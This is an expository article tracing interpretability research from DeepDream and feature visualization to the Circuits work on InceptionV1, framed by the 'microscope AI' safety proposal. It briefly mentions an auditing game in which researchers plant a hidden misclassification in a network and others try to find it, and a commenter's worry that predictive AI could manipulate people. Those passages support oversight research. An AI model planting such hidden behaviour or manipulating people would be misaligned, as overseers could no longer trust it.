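# Feature Visualization, Circuits and the OpenAI Microscope: The Research Behind Microscope AI

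## The idea of learning from a network's insides, 2015 to 2019

Microscope AI is a proposal for extracting knowledge from a powerful machine-learning model without letting the model act in the world. Researchers would train the model to predict data, study its internal workings, and base their own decisions on what they found. The idea came out of a research programme led by Chris Olah, first at Google Brain and then at OpenAI. Between 2015 and 2021, its members tried to work out what the individual parts of image-recognition networks do. Dario Amodei, who later founded the AI company Anthropic with Olah and others, recalls a decades-old consensus that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes", and counts Olah among the first to try to understand them systematically.

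### How an image classifier works

The group did most of its work on one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) presented it in *Going deeper with convolutions* as their entry in that year's ImageNet challenge, an annual image recognition contest that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) document in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million labelled photographs, and the programs then had to pick the right label out of 1,000 for new photographs. Some of the distinctions are hard for people too, such as Siberian husky versus Eskimo dog. According to Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, the usual measure of success is how often the correct label is missing from a program's five best guesses. This error rate fell from 16.4% for AlexNet, the 2012 winner, to 6.7% for GoogLeNet.

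The input to InceptionV1 is a grid of 224 × 224 pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A stack of layers turns this grid into other grids of numbers, one after the other. A neuron in the first layer takes in a patch of 7 × 7 pixels, which makes 147 numbers. It multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative:

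activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₄₇x₁₄₇ + b)

Here the x's are the pixel values, the w's are the weights and b is the constant. Suppose the weights are positive on the left half of the patch and negative on the right half. The activation is high when the patch is bright on the left and dark on the right, so the neuron detects vertical edges.

"Convolutional" refers to the reuse of weights. The network applies the same 147 weights at 112 × 112 positions across the picture, because an edge looks the same wherever it lies. Each detector therefore produces a grid of activations, called a channel. The first layer has 64 detectors and so 64 channels. Neurons in the next layer do the same arithmetic on those 64 channels instead of on the three colours, so they can respond to combinations of edges. Later layers combine those combinations.

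Szegedy and colleagues built most of the network from nine blocks of a design they named Inception. Each block runs filters of 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 positions in parallel, alongside a pooling step that keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, and joins the results into one stack of channels. Further pooling layers between some of the blocks shrink the grid. The output has 28 × 28 positions and 256 channels after the first block, and 7 × 7 positions and 1,024 channels after the last. The late layers therefore have many detectors but only a rough record of where in the picture each one responded. The network averages each of the 1,024 channels over its positions, and a final layer computes a score for each category as a weighted sum of these averages. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The network is 22 layers deep, counting only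 layers with weights.

The weights start out random, so the network's first guesses are worthless. For each batch of training photographs, a program computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the correct labels a low probability. The program then uses calculus to find, for each weight, how quickly the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next batch. This method is called gradient descent. After enough steps the network classifies well, but nobody has specified what a neuron in the middle should detect, so the designers know every weight and the rule that produced it without knowing what the weights do.

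### From DeepDream to single neurons

In *Inceptionism*, a June 2015 post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka reversed the training procedure by holding the network's weights fixed and adjusting the image. To find out what a network classifies as a banana, they started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels to raise the banana score. This worked badly on its own, but much better once they required the image to share some statistics of natural photographs, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels.

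In a result that has become a standard example, the images that scored highest as dumbbells also contained muscular arms. The three engineers thought the network might never have processed a picture of a dumbbell without someone lifting it, and they recommended using such images to check what a network has learned.

In a second version, they started from an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and amplified whatever was already active in it. If a cloud produced some activity in bird detectors, the procedure made the cloud slightly more bird-like, which increased the activity, and after many rounds a detailed bird appeared in the sky. Low layers produced strokes and ornamental patterns, while high layers produced animals and buildings. Google released the code under the name DeepDream, and the pictures started a small art movement.

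DeepDream was an imprecise scientific tool because it amplified an entire layer at once, maximising the sum of the squared activations of all its channels. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article named after the method, Olah and his coauthors mostly maximised the activation of a single channel instead. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describe this as the step from showing what is "interesting to the network" to showing what individual neurons do. They report detectors for buttons, patches of cloth and buildings in the middle layers. Olah later recalled that, after about three years with many dead ends, it took about two more years to understand what DeepDream meant and how to use it as a scientific tool.

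### The telescope comparison

Olah had already proposed in a January 2015 essay, *Visualizing Representations*, that people can also use a network to learn about its data. He compared the network to a telescope. An astronomer may learn something about the telescope from how it magnifies the sky, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". Olah even argued that understanding a model must imply understanding its data, because what the model has learned is structure in that data.

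The essay gives a small example using a word embedding, a table learned from a large body of text that gives each word a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. Subtracting the list for "woman" from the list for "man" gives a direction, and words can be ranked by how far they lie along it. In an embedding that Stanford researchers had trained on Wikipedia, words from the military, leadership and sport were at the masculine end, and words from childbirth, romance, healthcare and entertainment were at the feminine end. Olah interpreted this as information about the culture that produced the text, and added that the results depend on many details. The pattern probably surprised few readers, but the example made a tacit impression explicit and measurable.

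The dumbbells show a limit of comparing a model to a telescope. If the engineers' guess was right, the images with arms accurately reflected the training photographs but were misleading about dumbbells. A model can only reveal what is in the data it was given, so anyone using it to learn about the world has to judge how closely that data resembles the world.

### The proposal

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger published the full proposal on 1 November 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, after long exchanges with Olah. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system with roughly the range of human abilities.) Hubinger presented the text as his interpretation of Olah's views, and Olah wrote underneath that it was "pretty accurate".

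The idea starts from Olah's view that nothing forces developers to build agents, systems that choose actions in the world in pursuit of a goal. People who worry about advanced AI mostly assume that someone will build agents, even though they regard them as the dangerous kind of AI. Developers could instead train a predictive model on a large amount of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and apply those insights to whatever they wanted to do. Hubinger allowed for either a person or an automated process to do the last step.

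A microscope AI differs from an "oracle" or "tool" AI, which is also meant to inform people but does so through its answers. Olah used Google Translate as an example. Someone who types in a sentence and reads the translation is using a tool. A microscope would be an interface for studying all the linguistic knowledge that Google Translate holds implicitly, including what it has learned about grammar, word choice and the relations between languages.

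Commenters on Hubinger's post disagreed about why microscope AI would be any safer. One, Gurkenglas, suggested that an oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas a microscope only forms an internal model that people then read. Olah endorsed this account. Another commenter, Ofer, objected that a microscope also needs training, for instance on predicting the next word of a text, and that the same worry about incentives applies there. For Ofer, the real difference was in what people do with the model after training. Steven Byrnes attributed the safety to a narrower property. He argued that the system does not model the consequences of its own outputs and so has no basis for manipulating anyone, but he considered it an open question whether any training procedure reliably produces such a system. Ofer's point seems right, because "microscope" describes a way of using a model,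 and the model could be safe to use that way even if training it was not safe.

Olah credited Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen, who had published an essay on using AI to augment human thinking, with deeply influencing the idea, and Nick Cammarata with coining the term. The name has caused some confusion because in April 2020, five months after Hubinger's post, OpenAI opened a website called the OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images of neurons in vision models. The website is a research aid, not an instance of the proposal.

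### Olah's doubts and his forecast

Olah mostly agreed with the writer Gwern Branwen that agents will outcompete systems that only inform, such as microscopes. Of four ways in which he thought interpretability might make AI safer, he ranked auditing first, deliberate design of models second, feedback on a model's reasoning during training third, and microscopes last. In auditing, developers inspect a model before release and start again if it has learned something dangerous. Olah's team practised this with a game in which one researcher tampered with a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both dogs and cats as rifles. A colleague then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's errors. Hubinger thought that microscopes could compete with agents for a while if the leading group of developers was far ahead of its rivals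 and had very good tools.

The ranking also reflects how much understanding each use requires. In a 2021 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah described a scale of success. At the bottom, researchers catch some dangerous faults some of the time, which is already useful. Near the top, they understand a system completely, and microscope AI is an even stronger version of that. Olah said microscope AI was harder to achieve than agents or oracles and "probably less competitive", and that he preferred it largely on aesthetic grounds.

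Whether anyone could reach the top of that scale depends on how networks change as they improve. Olah expected models to become harder to understand, then easier, then harder again. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models are confusing, in Olah's view because they lack the capacity for the right concepts and use muddled ones instead. As models improve further, up to about human level, their concepts become crisper and easier to recognise. Beyond that, the concepts stay crisp but grow alien, and people need more and more effort to grasp them.

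Hubinger's post relied on one comparison, Olah's finding that InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than AlexNet. That is little evidence for a curve that extends past human ability. Greater capacity, in the sense of size, cannot explain the difference, because InceptionV1 is the smaller network, with 7 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) against AlexNet's 60 million by the count in *The History Began from AlexNet* (2018). InceptionV1 is also deeper and more accurate, and its filters follow a different design, so comparing only these two networks cannot show which difference made the concepts clearer. Systematic tests of the forecast came later.

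### What the research had to show

Microscope AI is plausible only if the insides of a trained network have meaning. Gradient descent only minimizes loss, so it could in principle produce a working classifier whose neurons correspond to nothing a person could name. Olah bet that networks do learn meaningful features and that someone willing to inspect every neuron could find them. He imagined the end product as something like computer code, perhaps as long as the Linux kernel, but readable and faithful to the network.

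People must also be able to read that meaning correctly. Daniel Filan, who reviewed Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, pointed out that clear concepts inside a system may still be hard to recover. He gave the example of human concepts, which other humans understand but neuroscientists still struggle to find in the wiring of the brain. Olah warned in the 2021 interview that interpretability researchers may be fooling themselves, and put more trust in findings that yield a concrete prediction about a network's behaviour. In the discussion of the post, his colleague Gabriel Goh proposed a stricter standard, that an interpretable version of a network should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy.

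Finally, the reading must teach people something they did not know. A fully legible network that contained only familiar ideas would be useful for auditing but not as a microscope. Olah had learned something new in a modest way, since studying ImageNet models had taught him a lot about how to tell dog breeds apart. Filan looked for a case in the board game Go, where programs had surpassed the best humans. Players had changed their views on corner openings by studying the programs' moves and estimated winning chances. But as far as Filan knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about Go from the programs' internals.

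## Images that show what a neuron detects, 2017 to 2019

Beyond the first layer, a neuron's weights apply to the outputs of other neurons rather than to pixels, so the weights alone do not show what the neuron detects. *Feature Visualization*, the 2017 article by Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert, explains how to find out by creating an image that the neuron responds to strongly. Over the next two years, the group used such images to build displays of whole decisions and then of whole layers, so misleading images would make the displays misleading too.

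### Following the gradient

The method applies the procedure behind the 2015 banana pictures to activations inside the network. A program again starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise a chosen activation. It chooses the direction of each step using the gradient, which lists how much a small change to each pixel would raise or lower that activation.

The objective is the number that the program raises. If it is the activation of one neuron at one position, a pattern forms at that place in the image. If it is the activation of a whole channel, copies of the pattern fill the image. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018), a follow-up article, explains that this happens because every pixel is near the centre of the regions that several of the channel's neurons respond to. DeepDream's objective covered a whole layer.

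To picture a class such as "banana", the program can raise either the class's score or the probability that the network computes from all the scores. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, recommended the score, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, without the image looking any more like a banana. Olah and his coauthors also got better pictures from scores, but thought the reason might just be that probabilities are harder to optimize.

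Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, write the general problem as finding the image x with the highest value of

L(x) − λR(x)

Here L is the objective, R is a regularization term that is large for images unlike photographs, and the constant λ sets the weight of R. Simonyan and colleagues used a class score for L and the sum of the squared pixel values for R, which discourages extreme colours.

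### Why the plain method produces noise

Without regularization, the method increases the neuron's activation but fills the image with high-frequency patterns, where values change sharply from one pixel to the next, and people can recognize little or nothing in it. An input to InceptionV1 contains about 150,000 adjustable numbers, and many combinations of them activate a neuron without resembling a photograph.

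The noise seems closely related to adversarial examples, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and changed the pixels by amounts people can hardly see. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph in their published sample an ostrich.

Olah and his coauthors did not fully understand where the patterns come from, but they suspected layers that shrink the grid. InceptionV1's first filters are seven pixels wide and move two pixels at a time, so the pixels in each row alternate between being covered four times and three times. Pixels covered four times tend to get larger changes. This creates a checkerboard in the gradient, and each further layer that shrinks the grid adds another.

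*Feature Visualization* sorts the remedies into three families. The first penalizes high frequencies directly, either by making R the total difference between neighbouring pixels or by blurring the image after each step. This also suppresses edges, which are real features that neurons often detect. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step. After a shift of a few pixels, an ear still activates a neuron that detects ears, but noise that depends on exact pixel positions no longer does.

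The third family uses a learned prior, a second network trained on real images that confines the search to realistic ones. It gives the most photographic results, but nobody can be sure whether a detail came from the classifier or from the second network. That is a serious drawback in a method meant to show what the classifier has learned, and *Feature Visualization* used no such prior. Olah and Satyanarayan later gave the absence of a learned prior as one reason to trust the pictures.

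The main technical contribution of "Feature Visualization" was to have the program adjust wave patterns instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of such waves, from broad gradations of light to fine ripples, and a Fourier transform calculates how much of each wave the image contains. In natural photographs the broad waves are much stronger. The program therefore adjusts the waves on a scale that gives every frequency equal energy, so that a typical step changes the broad shapes more than the fine texture. The red, green and blue values of a photograph also tend to rise and fall together, so the researchers measured these correlations in the training images and switched to colour coordinates without them.

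The program's choice of coordinates does not, in principle, change which image is best, but it influences which of many local optima the search reaches. A local optimum is an image that no small change improves. "Feature Visualization" leaves open whether its coordinates merely speed up the search or also act as a regularizer.

The complete recipe runs for 2,560 steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program does the following:

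- pads the image by 16 pixels
- shifts it by up to 16 pixels
- rescales it by up to 5%
- rotates it by up to 5 degrees
- shifts it again by up to 8 pixels
- crops the padding

The recipe works on InceptionV1 but not on many newer networks. Fel and colleagues found that it fails on large modern classifiers however many transformations are added, because high frequencies eventually appear in the images. Their fix holds the strength of each wave at its average in real photographs and lets the program adjust only the wave's position. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, made class images for ResNet50, a widely used classifier, and checked whether the network assigned them to the intended class. It did so for 21% of the images made with the 2017 method, 29% of those made with Fel and colleagues' method and 99.9% of those made with VITAL. VITAL matches the distribution of activations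 inside the network to that for real images of the class. This makes it more like showing dataset examples, with the weaknesses described below.

### Several patterns behind one neuron

Even a clear image can be incomplete, as an invented example shows. Suppose an image has only two properties: p, how closely it matches a striped pattern, and q, how closely it matches a spotted one. Neither can be negative. The neuron outputs the larger of the two, and the regularization term is half the sum of their squares:

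objective = max(p, q) − ½(p² + q²)

If the noise happens to start at p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the neuron outputs 0.2. A small change in q would not change that output, so the gradient does not push q up. The gradient is 1 − p for stripes and −q for spots. If each step is half the gradient, p goes from 0.2 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, while q shrinks from 0.1 to 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. The search approaches pure stripes, where the objective is 0.5. Pure spots would have scored the same, and the search would have approached them if q had started slightly higher than p. Someone who sees only the striped image will conclude that the neuron detects stripes.

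Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) had encountered this problem in a real network in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*. AlexNet's "grocery store" neuron has to respond both to rows of produce and to a shopfront seen from the car park, and a single image tends to mix fragments of the two. They sorted the training photographs of a class into ten clusters, averaged 15 photographs from the middle of each, and started one search from each average. The searches produced separate pictures of shopfronts, cashiers and fruit.

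*Feature Visualization* describes a simpler solution, optimizing several images together and rewarding them for being different. In the invented example, the program could create two images, add their objectives, and subtract their similarity, which is 1 if the patterns are the same and 0 if they differ. Two striped images would then score 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, and a striped one with a spotted one would score 1.

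For real images the authors borrowed a measure of similarity from programs that imitate painting styles. For each image, the program multiplies the activations of every pair of channels at each position and adds up the products over all positions. The resulting table G records which channels are active together, but not where. The diversity term for two images a and b is

−(G_a · G_b) / (‖G_a‖ ‖G_b‖)

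which is lowest, at −1, when the two tables are proportional to each other. The program adds this term for every pair of images and maximizes the total along with the usual objective.

The diversity term changed how the authors interpreted unit 143 in the layer mixed4a. The image made without it contains two eyes and edges that curve downwards, so the neuron appears to detect the top of a dog's head. With the term, some images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards. The authors concluded that the neuron mostly responds to the texture of fur. Dataset examples broadly confirmed this, including a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur.

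The diversity term pushes images to differ, which can introduce irrelevant details, including eyes. It also does not always separate things where a person would. For a neuron that responds to balls, it produced several kinds of ball but did not neatly separate footballs from golf balls.

### Why not just look at photographs?

"Feature Visualization" uses dataset examples to check its images but does not rely on them alone, mainly because optimization separates what causes a neuron to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. If a neuron responds to beaks, for example, the photographs that excite it most will also contain feathers, branches and sky, and a viewer cannot tell from them which feature matters. An image optimized from noise should acquire only what raises the activation. Optimization can also answer questions for which no photograph exists, such as how an image would have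 to change for a second neuron to respond as well.

This argument is sound in principle, but optimization does not separate causes from correlations perfectly. Görgün and colleagues point out that a neuron for part of an animal's face can become associated with grass, because most of the training photographs of animals were taken outdoors. Grass can then appear in the optimized image. "Cause" here also means a cause of the activation, not of anything in the world. Arms raised the dumbbell score in the 2015 pictures, so optimization kept them. "Feature Visualization" acknowledges that photographs have the advantage of showing what excites a neuron weakly as well as strongly, whereas optimization shows only the extreme. Researchers later tested whether the images help volunteers predict a neuron's behaviour.

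### Neurons and directions

"Feature Visualization" also questioned whether individual neurons were the right objects to study. The diversity term revealed a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and cars, an early example of what the group later called a polysemantic neuron. If some neurons have no single meaning, the network's concepts may correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer.

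Szegedy and colleagues argued in 2013 that single neurons are no more meaningful than random directions. In networks trained on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, they saw as much in common among the images that most activated a random direction as among those that most activated a single neuron. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues ran a more systematic test and reached the opposite conclusion. They used photographs in which people had marked objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, and counted a neuron as a detector for a concept if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the areas marked for that concept. They then rotated the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, replacing its 256 neurons with 256 random directions that together carry the same information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%.

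The second result is stronger because it does not depend on someone finding a theme in a row of pictures. But the test covers only concepts on the researchers' list, and the required overlap was low, at 4% of the combined area. The two findings are compatible, since Olah and his coauthors found that random directions often seem readable, but less often than neurons do. They said they had "almost no clue how to select meaningful directions". Feature visualization works for any direction, since the objective can be a weighted sum of activations. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a large learned list.

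### From detectors to decisions

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and their coauthors combined images of what neurons detect with the neurons' activations for a particular photograph and the effect of those activations on the network's label. The images alone do not explain why the network gave the photograph that label.

They called the first combination a semantic dictionary. It lists the most active neurons at a chosen position in the photograph and shows the feature visualization of each. A researcher sees a picture of a floppy ear instead of learning only that "neuron 538 fired a little bit". In their main example, a photograph of a puppy and a kitten, the dictionary for a spot on the puppy's head shows detectors for floppy ears, snouts and fur.

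"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" uses pictures rather than verbal labels because labels lose information. InceptionV1 has several detectors that could all be labeled "floppy ear", but they seem to differ in the ear's droop, length and surroundings. Other patterns look familiar but have no name, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water. A network might also learn abstractions so alien to people that words could not describe them at all. Microscope AI depends on people learning something new, and a picture can at least show them such an abstraction, though recognizing a pattern is easier than knowing what it is useful for.

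Attribution links the detectors to the decision. The simplest attribution method, by Simonyan and colleagues, highlights the pixels whose change would most affect a class's score. Olah and Satyanarayan considered single pixels too far removed from concepts, and asked instead how much each detector contributed. Their estimate is

contribution = activation × (change in the score per unit of activation)

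In an invented example, if a floppy-ear detector has an activation of 3 and each extra unit would raise the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.5, the detector contributes 1.5 to that score. For the photograph of the puppy and kitten, the floppy-ear detectors raised the "Labrador retriever" score. The same calculation works between two hidden layers, so a researcher can also use it to examine which earlier detectors contributed to the floppy-ear detectors' activations.

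The formula treats the rest of the network as linear, though it isn't. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the invented neuron outputs 0.9, and the formula credits all of that to the stripes and nothing to the spots. Yet without the stripes the output would fall only to 0.8. The authors knew of such problems and wrote that no attribution method was clearly right. They trusted the results most between adjacent layers, where the relation is almost linear, and least when tracing an output all the way back to the pixels.

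A single photograph also activates tens of thousands of neurons, too many to examine one by one. "The Building Blocks of Interpretability" summarized them in a handful of groups. It arranged a layer's activations in a table, with a row for each position and a column for each channel, and approximated the table using non-negative matrix factorization. Each group consists of a map of positions and a mixture of channels that tend to be active there, and a feature visualization shows what the mixture detects. No number in a group can be negative, so groups can only add to one another, which the paper reports made them easier to interpret. The summary loses some detail, and the groups apply only to that photograph.

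### Activation atlases

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) gives an overview of a whole layer by examining the combinations of neurons that activate together in practice. It compares neurons to letters and these combinations to words, which tell a learner of English far more than the alphabet does.

The researchers fed one million ImageNet photographs to InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all channels in a layer at one random position in each, which gave a list of several hundred numbers per photograph. The UMAP algorithm placed each list as a point on a flat map, with similar lists close together. The researchers then laid a grid over the map, averaged the lists in each cell and generated an image for each average. The objective used to generate the images put more weight on matching the average's proportions among the neurons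 than on activating them strongly. The researchers also used attribution to label each cell with the class it most supports.

Across the atlas of a middle layer, mixed4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, then to bare ground, beaches and open water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions. Sand and water are separate in this layer, but in a later one they merge into a single pattern that supports the class "sandbar". Carter (2019), in a Google blog post also titled *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, notes that the atlas for the class "artichoke" includes purple flowers, presumably the plant's blossoms, which might be new to viewers who have only seen artichokes in a shop.

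An activation atlas depends on the layout algorithm and grid size as well as on the network. Averaging can hide features that share a grid cell, and the atlas shows only combinations of activations that occur in the sampled photographs.

The most convincing evidence came from comparing two classes, "grey whale" and "great white shark". One of the shark's patterns looked like a baseball. The researchers guessed that a single detector was responding both to red stitching and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network then classified it as a "great white shark". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and about two in five photographs switched to the intended class. Patches that a computer has optimized to fool a network are far more reliable, but here people had found the weakness by looking at a picture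 and predicted its effect. Olah considered concrete predictions like this a safeguard against self-deception.

The comparison of "frying pan" with "wok" exposed a different kind of error. The network sensibly associated woks with rounder, deeper shapes, but it also used noodles as evidence for a wok. OpenAI, which announced the work jointly with Google, reported that noodles in the corner of a frying-pan photograph fooled the network 45% of the time. The best of the other patches succeeded up to 93% of the time. Carter and colleagues suspected that the training set had more pictures of noodles in woks than in frying pans. OpenAI called the association "correlated, but not causal" and compared it to the errors behind unfair or biased decisions. The atlas made the association visible, but the researchers needed prior knowledge of cookware to recognize it as an error.

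## Tracing connections between neurons, and the OpenAI Microscope, 2020 to 2021

Attribution explains one photograph at a time, whereas the weights between neurons are the same for every photograph. Researchers who know what two connected neurons detect can therefore try to interpret the weights between them as a step in a computation, and check that interpretation on any image. Olah began to do this in 2018, and from 2020 his team at OpenAI published the results as the Circuits thread, a series of short articles in the online journal Distill. Distill described the plan as studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. The network has about 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group effort. Outsiders could join through an open chat channel, and Distill asked readers to treat the articles as "early stage exploratory research".

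### Three claims

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, the essay that opened the thread in March, made three claims about neural networks:

- **Features** are the basic units of a network. They correspond to directions, and often a single neuron is enough.
- **Circuits** are sets of features together with the weights that connect them. People can study and understand them rigorously.
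- **Universality** means that similar features and circuits form in different networks, trained on different tasks.

Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative. They modeled them on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept Schwann's first two, but his third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought a strong claim was worth stating even if it might prove wrong. Many researchers doubted the team's first claim, suspecting that networks respond mainly to texture and that earlier reports of meaningful neurons were mistaken. The team had only anecdotal evidence for universality.

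The essay also defends working on such a small scale. True statements about a whole network are hard to find, but a claim about a few neurons can be tested and shown to be false. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what changes when they edit its weights.

### Ten neurons that detect curves

The team's main test case was a group of ten neurons in the layer mixed3b. They respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in its own range of orientations. Curves are slightly more complex than edges, which nearly everyone agreed networks detect, and are easy to draw for experiments.

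Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves. Four concern the neurons' behaviour. Feature visualization produces images of curves. The photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation. Drawn curves also activate it, but straight lines and sharp corners do so only weakly. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell as that of the neuron for the next orientation rose. The other three kinds of evidence come from the weights: how earlier neurons produce the response, how later neurons use it, and whether a person can rebuild the detector from the explanation.

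*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines neuron 379, one of the ten, in most detail. Without seeing the activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. Strong activations reliably indicated a curve. But the neuron responded to 11% of the image patches in the dataset, mostly weakly, and many of the weak responses came from images labelled unrelated. When the team weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output.

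The researchers put the rest down to labelling errors and noisy images. Attribution revealed faint curves that Cammarata had overlooked, and the researchers suggested that the neuron was better than a person at detecting them. This explanation may be right, but it is a convenient way to account for nearly half of the output, and the labels came from one person who was also testing the hypothesis.

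The drawn curves gave clearer results, with some raising the activation to 24 standard deviations above its dataset average. They also exposed a weakness, because barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. The ten neurons leave two large gaps in the range of orientations. Neurons that respond to curves in two orientations help fill these gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, later found more curve detectors with a sparse autoencoder.

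Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. Labelling these neurons takes more judgement. Neuron 406 in mixed4a, for example, responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, but without the dataset examples it looks like a curve detector with odd secondary responses.

### How the weights build a curve

The ten neurons get most of their input from line detectors and simpler, early curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each relative position, connects each early curve detector to each full one. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. The full detector adds up the evidence for a short tangent curve at each point along the longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative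 weights at the same points.

An invented 3 × 3 grid shows the arithmetic. It connects an early detector of small arched pieces to a detector of whole arches:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Centre | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A second grid, for pieces that bend the opposite way, has −2 wherever the first has 2, and 0 elsewhere. The constant b is −3. Each early detector outputs 1 wherever it finds its piece.

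- A whole arch has arched pieces at the three places with weight 2, so the activation is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3.
- An arch with its right-hand piece missing gives 2 + 2 − 3 = 1.
- A wavy line that begins as an arch but bends the other way on the right gives 2 + 2 − 2 − 3 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0.
- A texture like roof tiles, with a small arch at all nine places, gives 3 − 3 = 0, because the weights in the first grid add up to 3.

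Without any negative weights, the texture would score 3, the same as a real arch.

In InceptionV1, the pattern of weights rotates with the orientation of the detector. The team called this equivariance, and because of it, an explanation of one neuron largely covers its whole family. The explanation is still approximate. Many smaller weights have no known role. The published grids also multiply two successive sets of weights, which leaves out a step where the network replaces negative numbers with zero.

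### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) extended the explanation back to the pixels, through a circuit of around 50,000 weights. Edge filters combine into rough lines, which combine into proper lines and early curves. These then combine into the full curves of mixed3b.

The team then took a blank network and set its weights by hand to carry out this algorithm, without training it or copying the original weights. In the 2020 conference talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah said that the reconstruction covered hundreds of neurons over five layers and that a small Python program filled in the weights. When the researchers showed both networks the same drawn curves, the responses of the hand-made neurons approximated those of the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

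In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), the philosopher Marcin Rabiza compares the experiment to mechanistic explanation in biology, where scientists take a system apart, assign a function to each part, and sometimes build a model from those parts to check their account. Rabiza takes the close resemblance between the two sets of detectors as evidence that the team had taken this part of InceptionV1 apart correctly.

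The hand-made version is the best evidence in the thread that people can understand a learned algorithm, because neurons built from a vague or mistaken account would not have worked. But it did not handle colours and textures as the original does. A match on drawn curves also does not meet Goh's standard, from the discussion of Hubinger's post, that an interpretable version should replace the original with no loss of accuracy.

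The work was also slow. The team had expected to understand the curve family in a week, but it took months. *Curve Detectors* says that the main function of most families is visible at a glance, and that the months went into details. A glance may often be enough for auditing, but extracting an algorithm from a network to use elsewhere requires the details.

### A feature the researchers had not expected

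Curves are an obvious thing for a vision system to detect, and biologists had already found curve detectors in animals. A family of fifteen neurons in mixed3a was more surprising. These neurons, which the team named high-low frequency detectors, respond when one side of their patch has fine detail and the other is smooth or blurred. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) gives typical examples such as the mesh of a microphone or the head feathers of a hummingbird in front of a blurred background. The neurons also respond where the texture changes without any object ending, so they detect more than object boundaries.

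Two clusters of neurons in the preceding layer supply most of the input. One responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, and neither depends much on orientation. The researchers separated them by applying non-negative matrix factorization to the weights, as they had earlier done with activations. A detector for fine detail on the left has positive weights from the fine-texture cluster on the left and negative ones on the right. The signs are reversed for the coarse-texture cluster. The other detectors in the family use the same two clusters in rotated arrangements.

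In the next layer, these neurons mostly help to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries, and these eight generally respond the same way whichever side is sharp. A negative weight can also count against a boundary by lowering a neuron's activation when the texture changes where the object should continue.

Olah and colleagues mention the hope that models might teach people better abstractions, which is also the hope behind microscope AI. They suggest that these detectors are perhaps "a small success" of this kind. The researchers did learn of a useful visual cue by inspecting a network rather than reading its answers. It is less clear how much they learned about the world, since photographers have long known that a blurred background sets off a sharp subject, and call the quality of the blur bokeh. The surprise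 was that a classifier had come to rely on changes in sharpness. Some neuroscientists suggested looking for similar neurons in animals, and a later experiment looked for them in mice.

### The same features in other networks

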